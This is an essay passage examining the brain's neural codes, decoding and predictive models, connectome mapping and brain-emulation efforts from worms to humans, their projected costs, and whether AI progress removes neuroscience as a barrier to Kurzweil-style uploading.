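The numbers in this calculation are rough. Kurzweil's estimate of a hundred trillion synapses would make the answer ten times smaller. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that hormones, genes and other processes also handle information in the brain. If he is right, counting spikes could underestimate the brain's power by many orders of magnitude. Continued exponential growth would make up for such errors within decades, as it would for the shortfall that Vinge's minority feared. Horgan's objection is more serious because it does not depend on the numbers. A computer could be fast enough to run a mind without anyone knowing what program to give it.

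### Candidates for the code

The oldest candidate is the rate code, in which a neuron conveys information by how often it fires. In the 1930s, the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that they fired faster as the stimulus got stronger, up to about 200 times a second. MIT Technology Review's *Cracking the Brain's Codes* (2014), by Christof Koch and Gary Marcus, gives the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that fires four times in a tenth of a second when an animal sees a vertical line, but perhaps only once if the line is tilted by 45 degrees, so a single spike reveals almost nothing about the line.

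In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes matters too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a pause, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing in a rate code, because each contains three spikes, but they can mean different things in a temporal code. A neuron can fire from zero to six times in six time slots, so a rate code can distinguish at most seven messages, while a temporal code can distinguish up to 2⁶, or 64. Certain neurons in male finches, for example, time their spikes precisely, staying silent until the bird reaches a particular moment in its song and then firing a burst of three to five spikes.

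Neuroscientists still disagree about how much the timing of spikes matters. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, explains that under a timing code, the receiving cells would combine spikes that arrive within roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds of one another, while under a rate code they would add up spikes over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Shin suspects that closely timed spikes have the most effect but that more widely spaced ones still have some. The brain might also use both codes, for example a timing code for signals from the senses and a rate code for feedback.

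Neural codes also differ in how many neurons share a message. In a population code, the message depends on many neurons together. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that they could infer the direction of a monkey's arm movement by averaging the directions for which each of many neurons fired most, giving more weight to the neurons that were firing more. Suppose one neuron fires most for movements to the right and another for movements upwards. If both respond equally, the average points diagonally up and to the right. If the first responds twice as strongly as the second, the average points about 27 degrees above horizontal.

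Francis Crick and Koch proposed in 1990 that large groups of neurons firing together about 40 times a second play a key part in consciousness. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried also found single neurons that respond to particular people, by recording from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and others responded both to pictures of Luke Skywalker and to his written name. Koch and Marcus estimate that between a hundred and a million neurons may represent a familiar name, so these findings do not mean that a patient has only one neuron for each celebrity.

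### Many codes instead of one

Koch told Horgan that he doubted the neural code would be as simple or universal as the genetic code. He and Marcus expect the brain's codes to be a "hodgepodge". The sounds that make up a word change within a fraction of a second, while smells come and go slowly, so it would make sense for the brain to represent them differently. Even within the eye, the meaning of a spike depends on which type of cell sent it. About twenty types of cell send signals down the optic nerve, and four spikes might indicate a small coloured blob if they come from one type and a moving grey pattern if they come from another.

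This supports Horgan's fourth premise, but it makes the task longer, not impossible. Computers also use many codes. A program that reads text files cannot display a photograph, yet engineers understand both formats. In Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will*, Horgan asked whether scientists would ever crack the neural code, and Koch replied "Of course". But Koch also compared the belief that people would understand even a mouse's brain within a decade to the belief that the rapture was imminent, and more than a decade later people still do not understand the mouse brain.

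Long-term memory may be the hardest part. The brain stores a skill or a childhood event largely by changing its synapses, so the memory persists when the neurons involved are not firing. In 2014 Koch and Marcus wrote that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how to infer memories from a diagram of the connections between neurons. Nor could anyone explain how the brain combines familiar ideas into a new one, such as "Barack Obama's maternal grandmother".

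### The cerebroscope

Rose imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that records everything happening in his brain while he watches a red bus come down the street. He argues that the recording would not reveal what he was experiencing, because his response depends on his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology* (Rainey, Martin and colleagues, 2020) quotes Rose's claim that the device could decode his experience only if it had been recording since his conception, or at least his birth. Horgan infers that no one can extract a mind from its brain and transfer it to another medium.

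That does not follow. Rose's past can affect how he sees a bus today only through traces it left in his brain and body, such as synapses that changed after his narrow escape. A copy that included those traces would react to buses as he does, even if nobody could tell which synapses held the memory.

However, the thought experiment does show that a recording of neural activity is not a copy of a mind. Most of what Rose remembers has nothing to do with buses, so a few seconds of spikes would leave it out. A recording also cannot respond to anything new. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every spike in a person's brain during an experience and later replaying them in the same neurons. They ask whether the experience would return. Either way, the replay would continue unchanged if someone asked the person a question, whereas an upload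 would have to reply.

An uploader does not need to understand the neural code but still has to know which physical details of the brain to copy. Photocopying works because the ink carries the text and the fibres in the paper do not matter. Nobody has yet established which details of a brain correspond to the ink. If Rose is right about hormones and genes, a perfect map of the synapses would omit part of the mind, and people who could not read the map might not notice what was missing.

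Horgan's argument is stronger against some kinds of enhancement than others. To give someone a memory of a city they have never visited, engineers would have to write it in the code that person's brain uses. Simpler additions may not require knowing the code, because brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes in place of thousands of sensory cells, yet many deaf people learn to understand speech with one. Koch himself described brains as adaptable enough to invent new codes when they need them.

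### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Even complete data may not reveal how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers fully understand. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment as the simulated chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

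| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors seemed necessary for just one game | They do basic jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
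| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some true influences, but others missing | Influence between some of these regions runs both ways |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but do not explain the computation |

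The methods did not reveal how the chip is organised. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, stores the result and starts again. Many computer science students learn this as undergraduates, but Jonas and Kording could not have worked it out from their results. The by-product rhythms are also a reason for caution about theories such as Crick and Koch's, since a rhythm can accompany a computation without contributing to it.

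Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a chip, and that their experiments were not ideal. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Removing transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. But it is just as hard to find a task that uses only one function of the brain, and the chip was easier to study in other ways, because its parts are identical and predictable and no data were missing.

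The experiment supports Horgan's view that neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain, but it undermines his premise that copying requires understanding. The enthusiasts' simulation ran the games even though none of these methods had explained the chip. To build it, the enthusiasts needed an accurate wiring diagram and a description of how a single transistor behaves. For a brain, researchers would need a wiring diagram and descriptions of hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random and have synapses that differ in strength and chemistry.

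### Decoding attempted speech

Researchers have made impressive progress in decoding, which means inferring from neural activity what a person is trying to do, seeing or thinking. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in his forties who can no longer speak clearly or move his limbs because of the nerve disease ALS. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

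Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than seven words a minute with his previous methods. People converse at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

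When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got up to 99.2 per cent of words right. In his own conversations, where sentences averaged about eleven words, it got 53 per cent of sentences completely right at the first attempt and another 26 per cent mostly right. If errors were independent, 53 per cent corresponds to about 94 per cent accuracy per word, whereas 99 per cent accuracy would have made about nine sentences in ten completely correct. Accuracy was lower in conversation partly because he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which tired him less but was harder to decode, and partly because the best decoder arrived late in the study. Card and colleagues caution that one man's results may not apply to other people.

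The language model also adds information that is missing from the neural signals. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a decoder identified 61.5 per cent of Mandarin characters correctly from neural signals alone. Adding a simple language model raised this to 73.1 per cent. The improvement came from statistics on which characters tend to follow one another in Chinese, not from additional neural data.

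Attempted speech is also easier to decode than private thought, because the neurons are preparing commands for muscles. Researchers have begun to decode imagined sentences. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, three participants silently spoke sentences that the researchers had given them. The decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the participants tried. These participants were still putting thoughts into words, and decoding a wordless memory is a different problem. Rainey and colleagues point out that an earlier project to decode dreams needed 30 to 45 hours of interviews with each participant to recognise a small number of objects.

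A decoder can work well without using the brain's own code. A mechanic can often diagnose a fault from the sound of an engine, although the sound does not move the car. Koch and Marcus warn that some patterns neuroscientists decode may similarly be side effects that the brain never uses.

### Predicting neural activity

Prediction goes in the opposite direction, from what an animal sees and does to the activity of its neurons. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched videos. They trained the shared core of an artificial neural network on the activity of about 66,000 of those neurons, from eight mice, and then adapted it to other mice.

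With less than half an hour of recordings from a new mouse, the model's predictions reached a typical score above 0.65, where 1 is the best that random variation in the neurons allows. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. The shared model also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the neurons most sensitive to the angle of a line, its estimate of the angle that excited them most was typically within 4 degrees.

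A year later, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Its best models predicted the next second of activity from the previous second with a correlation of 0.25. When the models instead received the video and the activity of 256 neighbouring neurons, the correlation rose to 0.37, which accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation. Unlike Wang and colleagues' score, this correlation is not adjusted for randomness in the neurons' activity, so the two are not comparable, and even a perfect model would score below 1.

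Making the models larger than 80 million parameters helped little, but adding more recordings continued to help. Models of that size are tiny compared with language models. For now, progress in predicting the mouse visual cortex depends more on collecting data from animals than on cheaper computing, which is a problem for a forecast based on the price of computing.

Willeke and colleagues admit that their models are hard to interpret, so a good prediction may provide little biological insight. But researchers can experiment on a model far more freely than on a mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* studied neurons that respond to a specific pattern in one part of the visual field while tolerating variation in another, and ran 10,000 image fragments through a model for each neuron. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse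 visual cortex* goes further towards an explanation by comparing neurons' responses with their wiring. It found that neurons that respond similarly to videos are more likely to be connected, both within and between visual areas.

### What uploading requires

Uploading a brain does not require decoding it, because the copy could understand its own memories even if nobody else could read them, just as people remember their childhoods without knowing anything about synapses. Engineers also do not need to fully understand how the brain thinks, provided that they know how its parts behave and which details matter.

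Uploading a mind would require much more demanding predictions than the mouse models make. Those models predict how some neurons in the visual cortex respond while a mouse watches a screen with its head held still. An upload would have to generate the activity of a whole brain, use each moment's activity to produce the next, and change its own connections as it learned. It would also have to preserve the person's memories, skills and character, and the mouse models contain nothing comparable. It would not have to match the original brain spike for spike, since a person's neurons respond differently each time the person sees the same picture.

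The neurons in these studies also came from many mice, with roughly 10,000 to 30,000 from each. Pooling them works because different mice have similar visual systems. Memories differ from person to person, so an upload would also need detailed measurements of one particular brain.

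## Progress in mapping and emulating brains

Some neuroscientists hope to copy brains the way enthusiasts copied the MOS 6502 chip, by mapping the parts and describing how each type of part behaves. They call such a copy a brain emulation.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style well, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. A good emulation of the person would contain the memory of that event, if the person still had it.

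### What an emulation needs

An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. AI programs trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the programs' mistakes, a step called proofreading.

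Two synapses that look alike on the map may differ in strength, and two neurons may differ in how readily they fire. These properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly do not reveal. Researchers can label some of these molecules by other methods. They can also record activity in a living brain and adjust a model's unknown values until its activity matches the recording. A copy that learns also needs rules for how its synapses change with use.

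Neural activity has to be recorded before the brain is mapped, because mapping destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found very few datasets that combine a recording and a map from the same animal.

In an online summary, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for whole-brain emulation: a model must include at least 95 per cent of the neurons, connect them according to an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and represent activity at the timescale of single spikes. A model could meet this standard and still be a poor copy. Nobody knows whether a good copy must also include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

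Allen and Greaves were therefore right that copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave. How long that takes depends on how much detail the copy needs, which researchers can investigate by trying to copy small brains first.

### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped synapse by synapse | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All of it, in about ten datasets | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
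| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord | Predict the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | Nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

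Nobody has recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, even the worm. Researchers have come closest in zebrafish larvae, covering about 80 per cent of the brain, and in worms, recording about half the neurons. These recordings usually last minutes or hours, with the animal's head held still, and most take between 1 and 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once, or 1.4 per cent of the brain.

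The worm *C. elegans* gives reason not to expect too much from a connectome, the map of a nervous system's wiring. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The connectome is a poor predictor of how activity spreads between neurons, partly because worm neurons also send chemical signals outside their synapses.

### The fly model of 2024

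The wiring has been more informative in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 neurons built from the connectome of a female fly's brain.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. A spike from another neuron pushes the voltage up if the connection is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. The voltage then leaks back towards −52, but if it reaches −45 first, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu and colleagues took these values from earlier work and chose only one themselves, the effect of a single synapse. At the value they chose, a resting neuron fires if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

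Researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of a fly's brain and checked a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

They also tested the model against living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to its predictions. The model was therefore right for 95 per cent of the types, although predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Of all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

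These are good results for a model that treats all neurons as identical and has no learning, hormones or neuromodulators. It did worse with inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are silent until stimulated, often leaving nothing to inhibit. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which probably releases signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Feeding and grooming are among the fly's simpler behaviours, so the missing details may matter more for complex ones.

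### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the virtual fly's brain, visual system and body all came from earlier publications. The new part was the link between brain and body, and Eon had not released the code for it, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

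Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the simulated senses to the brain and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. Some of these neurons steer and others set the walking speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The simulated fly's vision hardly affects its behavior, and the model cannot learn or become hungry.

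The controllers could already produce a realistic walk, so the video is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team showed the problem with a "digital sphinx", described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a worm's simulated nervous system to a fly's body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning, and the fly walked even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might do as well in Eon's fly. Shiu accepted that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it an embodied model.

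The control with shuffled connections in the 2024 study answers Turaga's objection for the feeding circuit, but Eon had published no such control for the fly in its video.

### The male fly's nervous system

The map that Eon used stops at the neck, but many of the neurons that control a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 an international consortium published a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with the two still joined. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The work took 44 person-years of labour, or about half an hour per neuron.

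Modellers can now trace signals from the eyes to the nerves that move the legs, and could replace some of Eon's hand-made links with real wiring. They will still have to estimate how strong each signal is.

The male map also suggests how accurate an emulation may need to be. Male and female flies court and fight very differently, yet only 12 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain. An emulation with errors in a small share of its connections might therefore behave quite unlike the original, although random errors may affect behaviour less than evolved differences do.

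Programmers soon used a simulation of the new connectome to play the video game DOOM. According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, they chose which neurons would turn the player and fire the gun. The fly's wiring therefore did not have to contain anything resembling skill at the game.

### Simulations larger than the maps

For mice and people, researchers can simulate far more neurons than they have mapped. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's cortex, the outer layers of its brain, on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to SciTechDaily, the model had nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and represented each neuron's branches. It had about eighty times as many neurons as anyone has mapped in a single piece of mouse brain. The team built the model from databases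 of cell types and of connections between regions, so its detailed wiring is not copied from any actual mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it a technical feat but "only the first step".

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a larger but less detailed simulation, with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation has as many neurons as that researcher's brain but reproduces almost none of its individual connections.

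Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain in reasonable detail takes about 10 exaflops, a thousand times the 10 petaflops in the usual comparison of brains with computers. That is only about 25 times the speed of the Fugaku supercomputer, or fewer than five doublings. They consider memory and the speed at which processors exchange data more serious hardware limits than raw computing power, and the shortage of biological data more serious still.

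### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford University announced a project on 2 November 2026 that aims to work without a connectome. Its researchers plan to scan about 100 people over five years, for a total of 14,000 hours or about 140 hours each, and to train an AI model to predict their brain activity, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Nine days later, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone.

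The *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), a page from the university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, describes a plan to record brain activity with two instruments. An MRI scanner will locate activity to within about a millimetre but respond slowly, while a helmet will detect the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but locate them poorly. The institute proposes that a model that has to match both sets of recordings will achieve a finer resolution than either, rivalling recordings from inside the skull.

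A cubic millimetre of human brain contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of spikes in those neurons could produce the same brain scan. More hours of scanning will reduce the noise but won't by themselves show which pattern occurred. Zanichelli and colleagues give such scans little space in their report because the scans lack the detail that emulation requires.

A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reaches a similar conclusion about digital twins in general. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a twin must represent one particular person and change as that person does, and its accuracy depends on how well researchers can measure the living brain. Zhang and colleagues expect future twins to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about typical circuits, and scans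 of the individual. Such a model would rely on likely guesses for most of a person's connections. That may be good enough for medicine, but it would lose many of the memories an upload is supposed to preserve.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports a published exchange on the question between Brunton and the researcher Patrick Mineault. The Stanford model could be useful even if this question remains unsettled. The project aims in part to predict where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one, and doctors could test those predictions on patients.

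Large brain projects have disappointed before. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 as a ten-year, billion-euro initiative that grew out of an attempt to simulate the human brain. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures* reports that nearly 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter questioning its science, and that a mediation committee then called for a complete overhaul.

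### What a map would cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page overview of a longer report, puts the cost of mapping at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. The cost would halve about 14 times in those 44 years, or about once every three years. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in a brain gives the cost of mapping the whole brain.

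| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 (worm, 1986) | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $100 (recent zebrafish larvae) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projected for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes much faster progress than the record so far. The cost fell from $16,500, the full report's more exact figure for the worm, to $100 in about 39 years, halving every 5.3 years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

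The overview suggests budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Assuming a cost of $100 per neuron in 2025, when each becomes affordable depends on how quickly that cost falls.

| Cost halves every | Mouse for $1 billion | Human for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2027 | 2030 |
| 3.1 years | 2034 | 2045 |
| 5.3 years | 2040 | 2059 |

Even the later dates may be optimistic, because neurons are harder to map in a mouse or human brain than in a zebrafish larva's. Microscopes have to image all of the tissue, and a mouse's brain has about eight times as much tissue per neuron as the larva's, while a human brain has nearly twenty times as much.

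However, new methods give some reason to expect a faster fall in costs. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Asimov Press. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. If each mouse neuron took half an hour to proofread, as in the male fly, the work would take fewer than 20,000 person-years, but mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

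In the Asimov Press essay, a contributor to the emulation report now estimates that mapping a mouse brain would cost $100 million and take about five years. Wellcome's cost estimate was 70 to 200 times higher. The new estimate relies on a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes, and on proteins that give each neuron a distinct colour. It also relies on PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google that can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, roughly a thirtieth of the time in Wellcome's estimate.

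Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods, so the $100 million cost is also a forecast. It equals $1.43 per neuron, close to the figure projected for 2030, but the two estimates come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement adds little support. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly emulation. The mouse connectome would not be ready by then, even on the five-year schedule.

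### Kurzweil's dates for the brain

Kurzweil forecast that scientists would understand every brain region in detail by the mid-2020s, but they do not. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, nobody can yet predict in detail how a human brain will respond to a given sight, task or treatment.

He reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. Twenty such doublings would have improved a scanner's resolution from a few millimetres to a few nanometres or, if he meant resolution by volume, to a few hundredths of a millimetre, about the size of a large neuron's cell body. Stanford's advanced MRI scanner still works at the scale of a millimetre. Researchers can see single synapses only by slicing dead tissue, so the best maps cannot follow a living person's brain as it changes.

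His argument also requires neuroscience to advance about as fast as information technology. By the overview's estimate, the amount of brain data researchers can collect has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, which is about 180-fold growth per decade. At fivefold per decade, going from a million recorded neurons to 86 billion would take about 70 years. Recording has progressed faster since 2008, growing about a hundredfold in 17 years, and at that rate the same increase would take a little over 40 years. Physical limits may prevent researchers from ever recording every neuron in a human brain, in which case they will have to infer much of the activity from the wiring and molecules.

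Kurzweil forecast uploading for about 2040, and specialists no longer dismiss the idea. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly, and a few decades for a human brain. If these estimates are right, Kurzweil's date may be too early by ten or twenty years, a much smaller error than many of his critics expected. But the estimates come largely from people who work on emulation and hope to attract funding for it, and emulating the worm has already taken forty years.

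The cost of a connectome is the easiest part to forecast because, as with the genome, researchers know roughly how much remains to be mapped. They have no similar estimate for the cell properties and learning rules that an emulation also needs. The fly should provide the first serious evidence of how much of this detail is necessary. If modellers can reproduce its learning and changing moods from the wiring and a few thousand cell types, the same approach may work for larger brains. If they have to measure the molecules at each of the fly's tens of millions of synapses, a human connectome at $1 per neuron would be only a small part of the cost of emulating a human brain.

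## Whether AI removes the biological limit

Copying a human brain requires far more knowledge of neurons than anyone has. Some of Kurzweil's critics assumed that building a machine with human abilities would require the same knowledge. If they were wrong, AI could surpass people while the brain is still poorly understood, and could then speed up the research needed for mind uploading and longer lives.

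### Does machine intelligence need brain science?

Allen and Greaves saw little hope of building a mind from scratch, so they expected that programmers would have to wait for neuroscientists. As late as 2019, Zador thought that only a machine built like a brain could match human abilities. The usual reply is that aircraft do not copy birds. Engineers borrowed the curved wing but used a propeller instead of flapping, and they did not need to know how birds land on branches.

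The artificial neuron, which adds up its inputs and passes on a signal, goes back to a 1943 model of nerve cells. But AI developers set the connections between artificial neurons by a training method that nobody has shown brains use. A program measures the network's error on some examples, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, adjusts all the connections slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

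The record of trained models is much better evidence than the analogy with flying, which cannot prove that thinking resembles flying in this respect. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and 22 to 35 per cent of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. None of these abilities came from a map of the brain or a theory of how it works.

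Models are still weak at doing research on their own. In the Anthropic data that Naam cites, AI completed no research task entirely alone. Developers may have to copy from the brain some way that people learn on the job, but they closed earlier gaps in language, programming and mathematics with more data, more computing power and better training methods, without waiting for neuroscience.

Allen and Greaves's premise that AI could not advance quickly without an understanding of the brain has therefore failed, and so has Zador's claim as it applies to language and reasoning. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route, since he expected detailed brain models to come before human-level AI. The critics' claims about the brain itself have held up much better. Neuroscience has not advanced at the pace of computing, and a wiring diagram is not enough to reproduce what a brain does.

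Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that engineers can model a system without understanding it. He was right, but he expected them to do it by scanning brains in ever finer detail. He cited functional MRI as a sign that scanners would capture a brain's activity as well as its structure. Fifteen years later, each point in such a scan still averages the activity of a great many neurons.

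Uploading, merging with machines and controlling ageing still depend on biology. Uploading means copying a particular person, so it isn't enough to build an intelligence that works differently from the brain. Merging requires implants that connect to living neurons and work safely for decades, however capable the computer is. Ageing happens in cells and tissues, so any treatment has to work there.

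AI may help neuroscience more than neuroscience helped AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is much easier to experiment on an artificial network than on a brain. Researchers studying the inner workings of AI systems found a mechanism that others later discovered in the brains of mice. He also thinks neuroscientists have yet to absorb the main lesson of AI, that a simple goal and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. If he is right, they should spend more time on what the brain is trying to learn and less on the details of each circuit.

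### Amodei's case for a compressed century

Amodei claims that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would direct experiments as a senior scientist directs graduate students, using laboratory robots or human assistants. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026. Current models meet part of the description, since they can prove previously unproved theorems, but they do not yet run whole research programmes alone.

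He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines are among his examples. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries happen, since the same few people often make several of them and some could have come years earlier. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them at once. He guesses that AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

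CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay was less avoidable than it looks in hindsight. Researchers first described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but could not guess their purpose until they had sequenced enough viruses to notice matching stretches. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses, and the editing tool followed in 2012. More and better researchers would probably have shortened the delay, but they would still have needed the viral sequences and the experiments.

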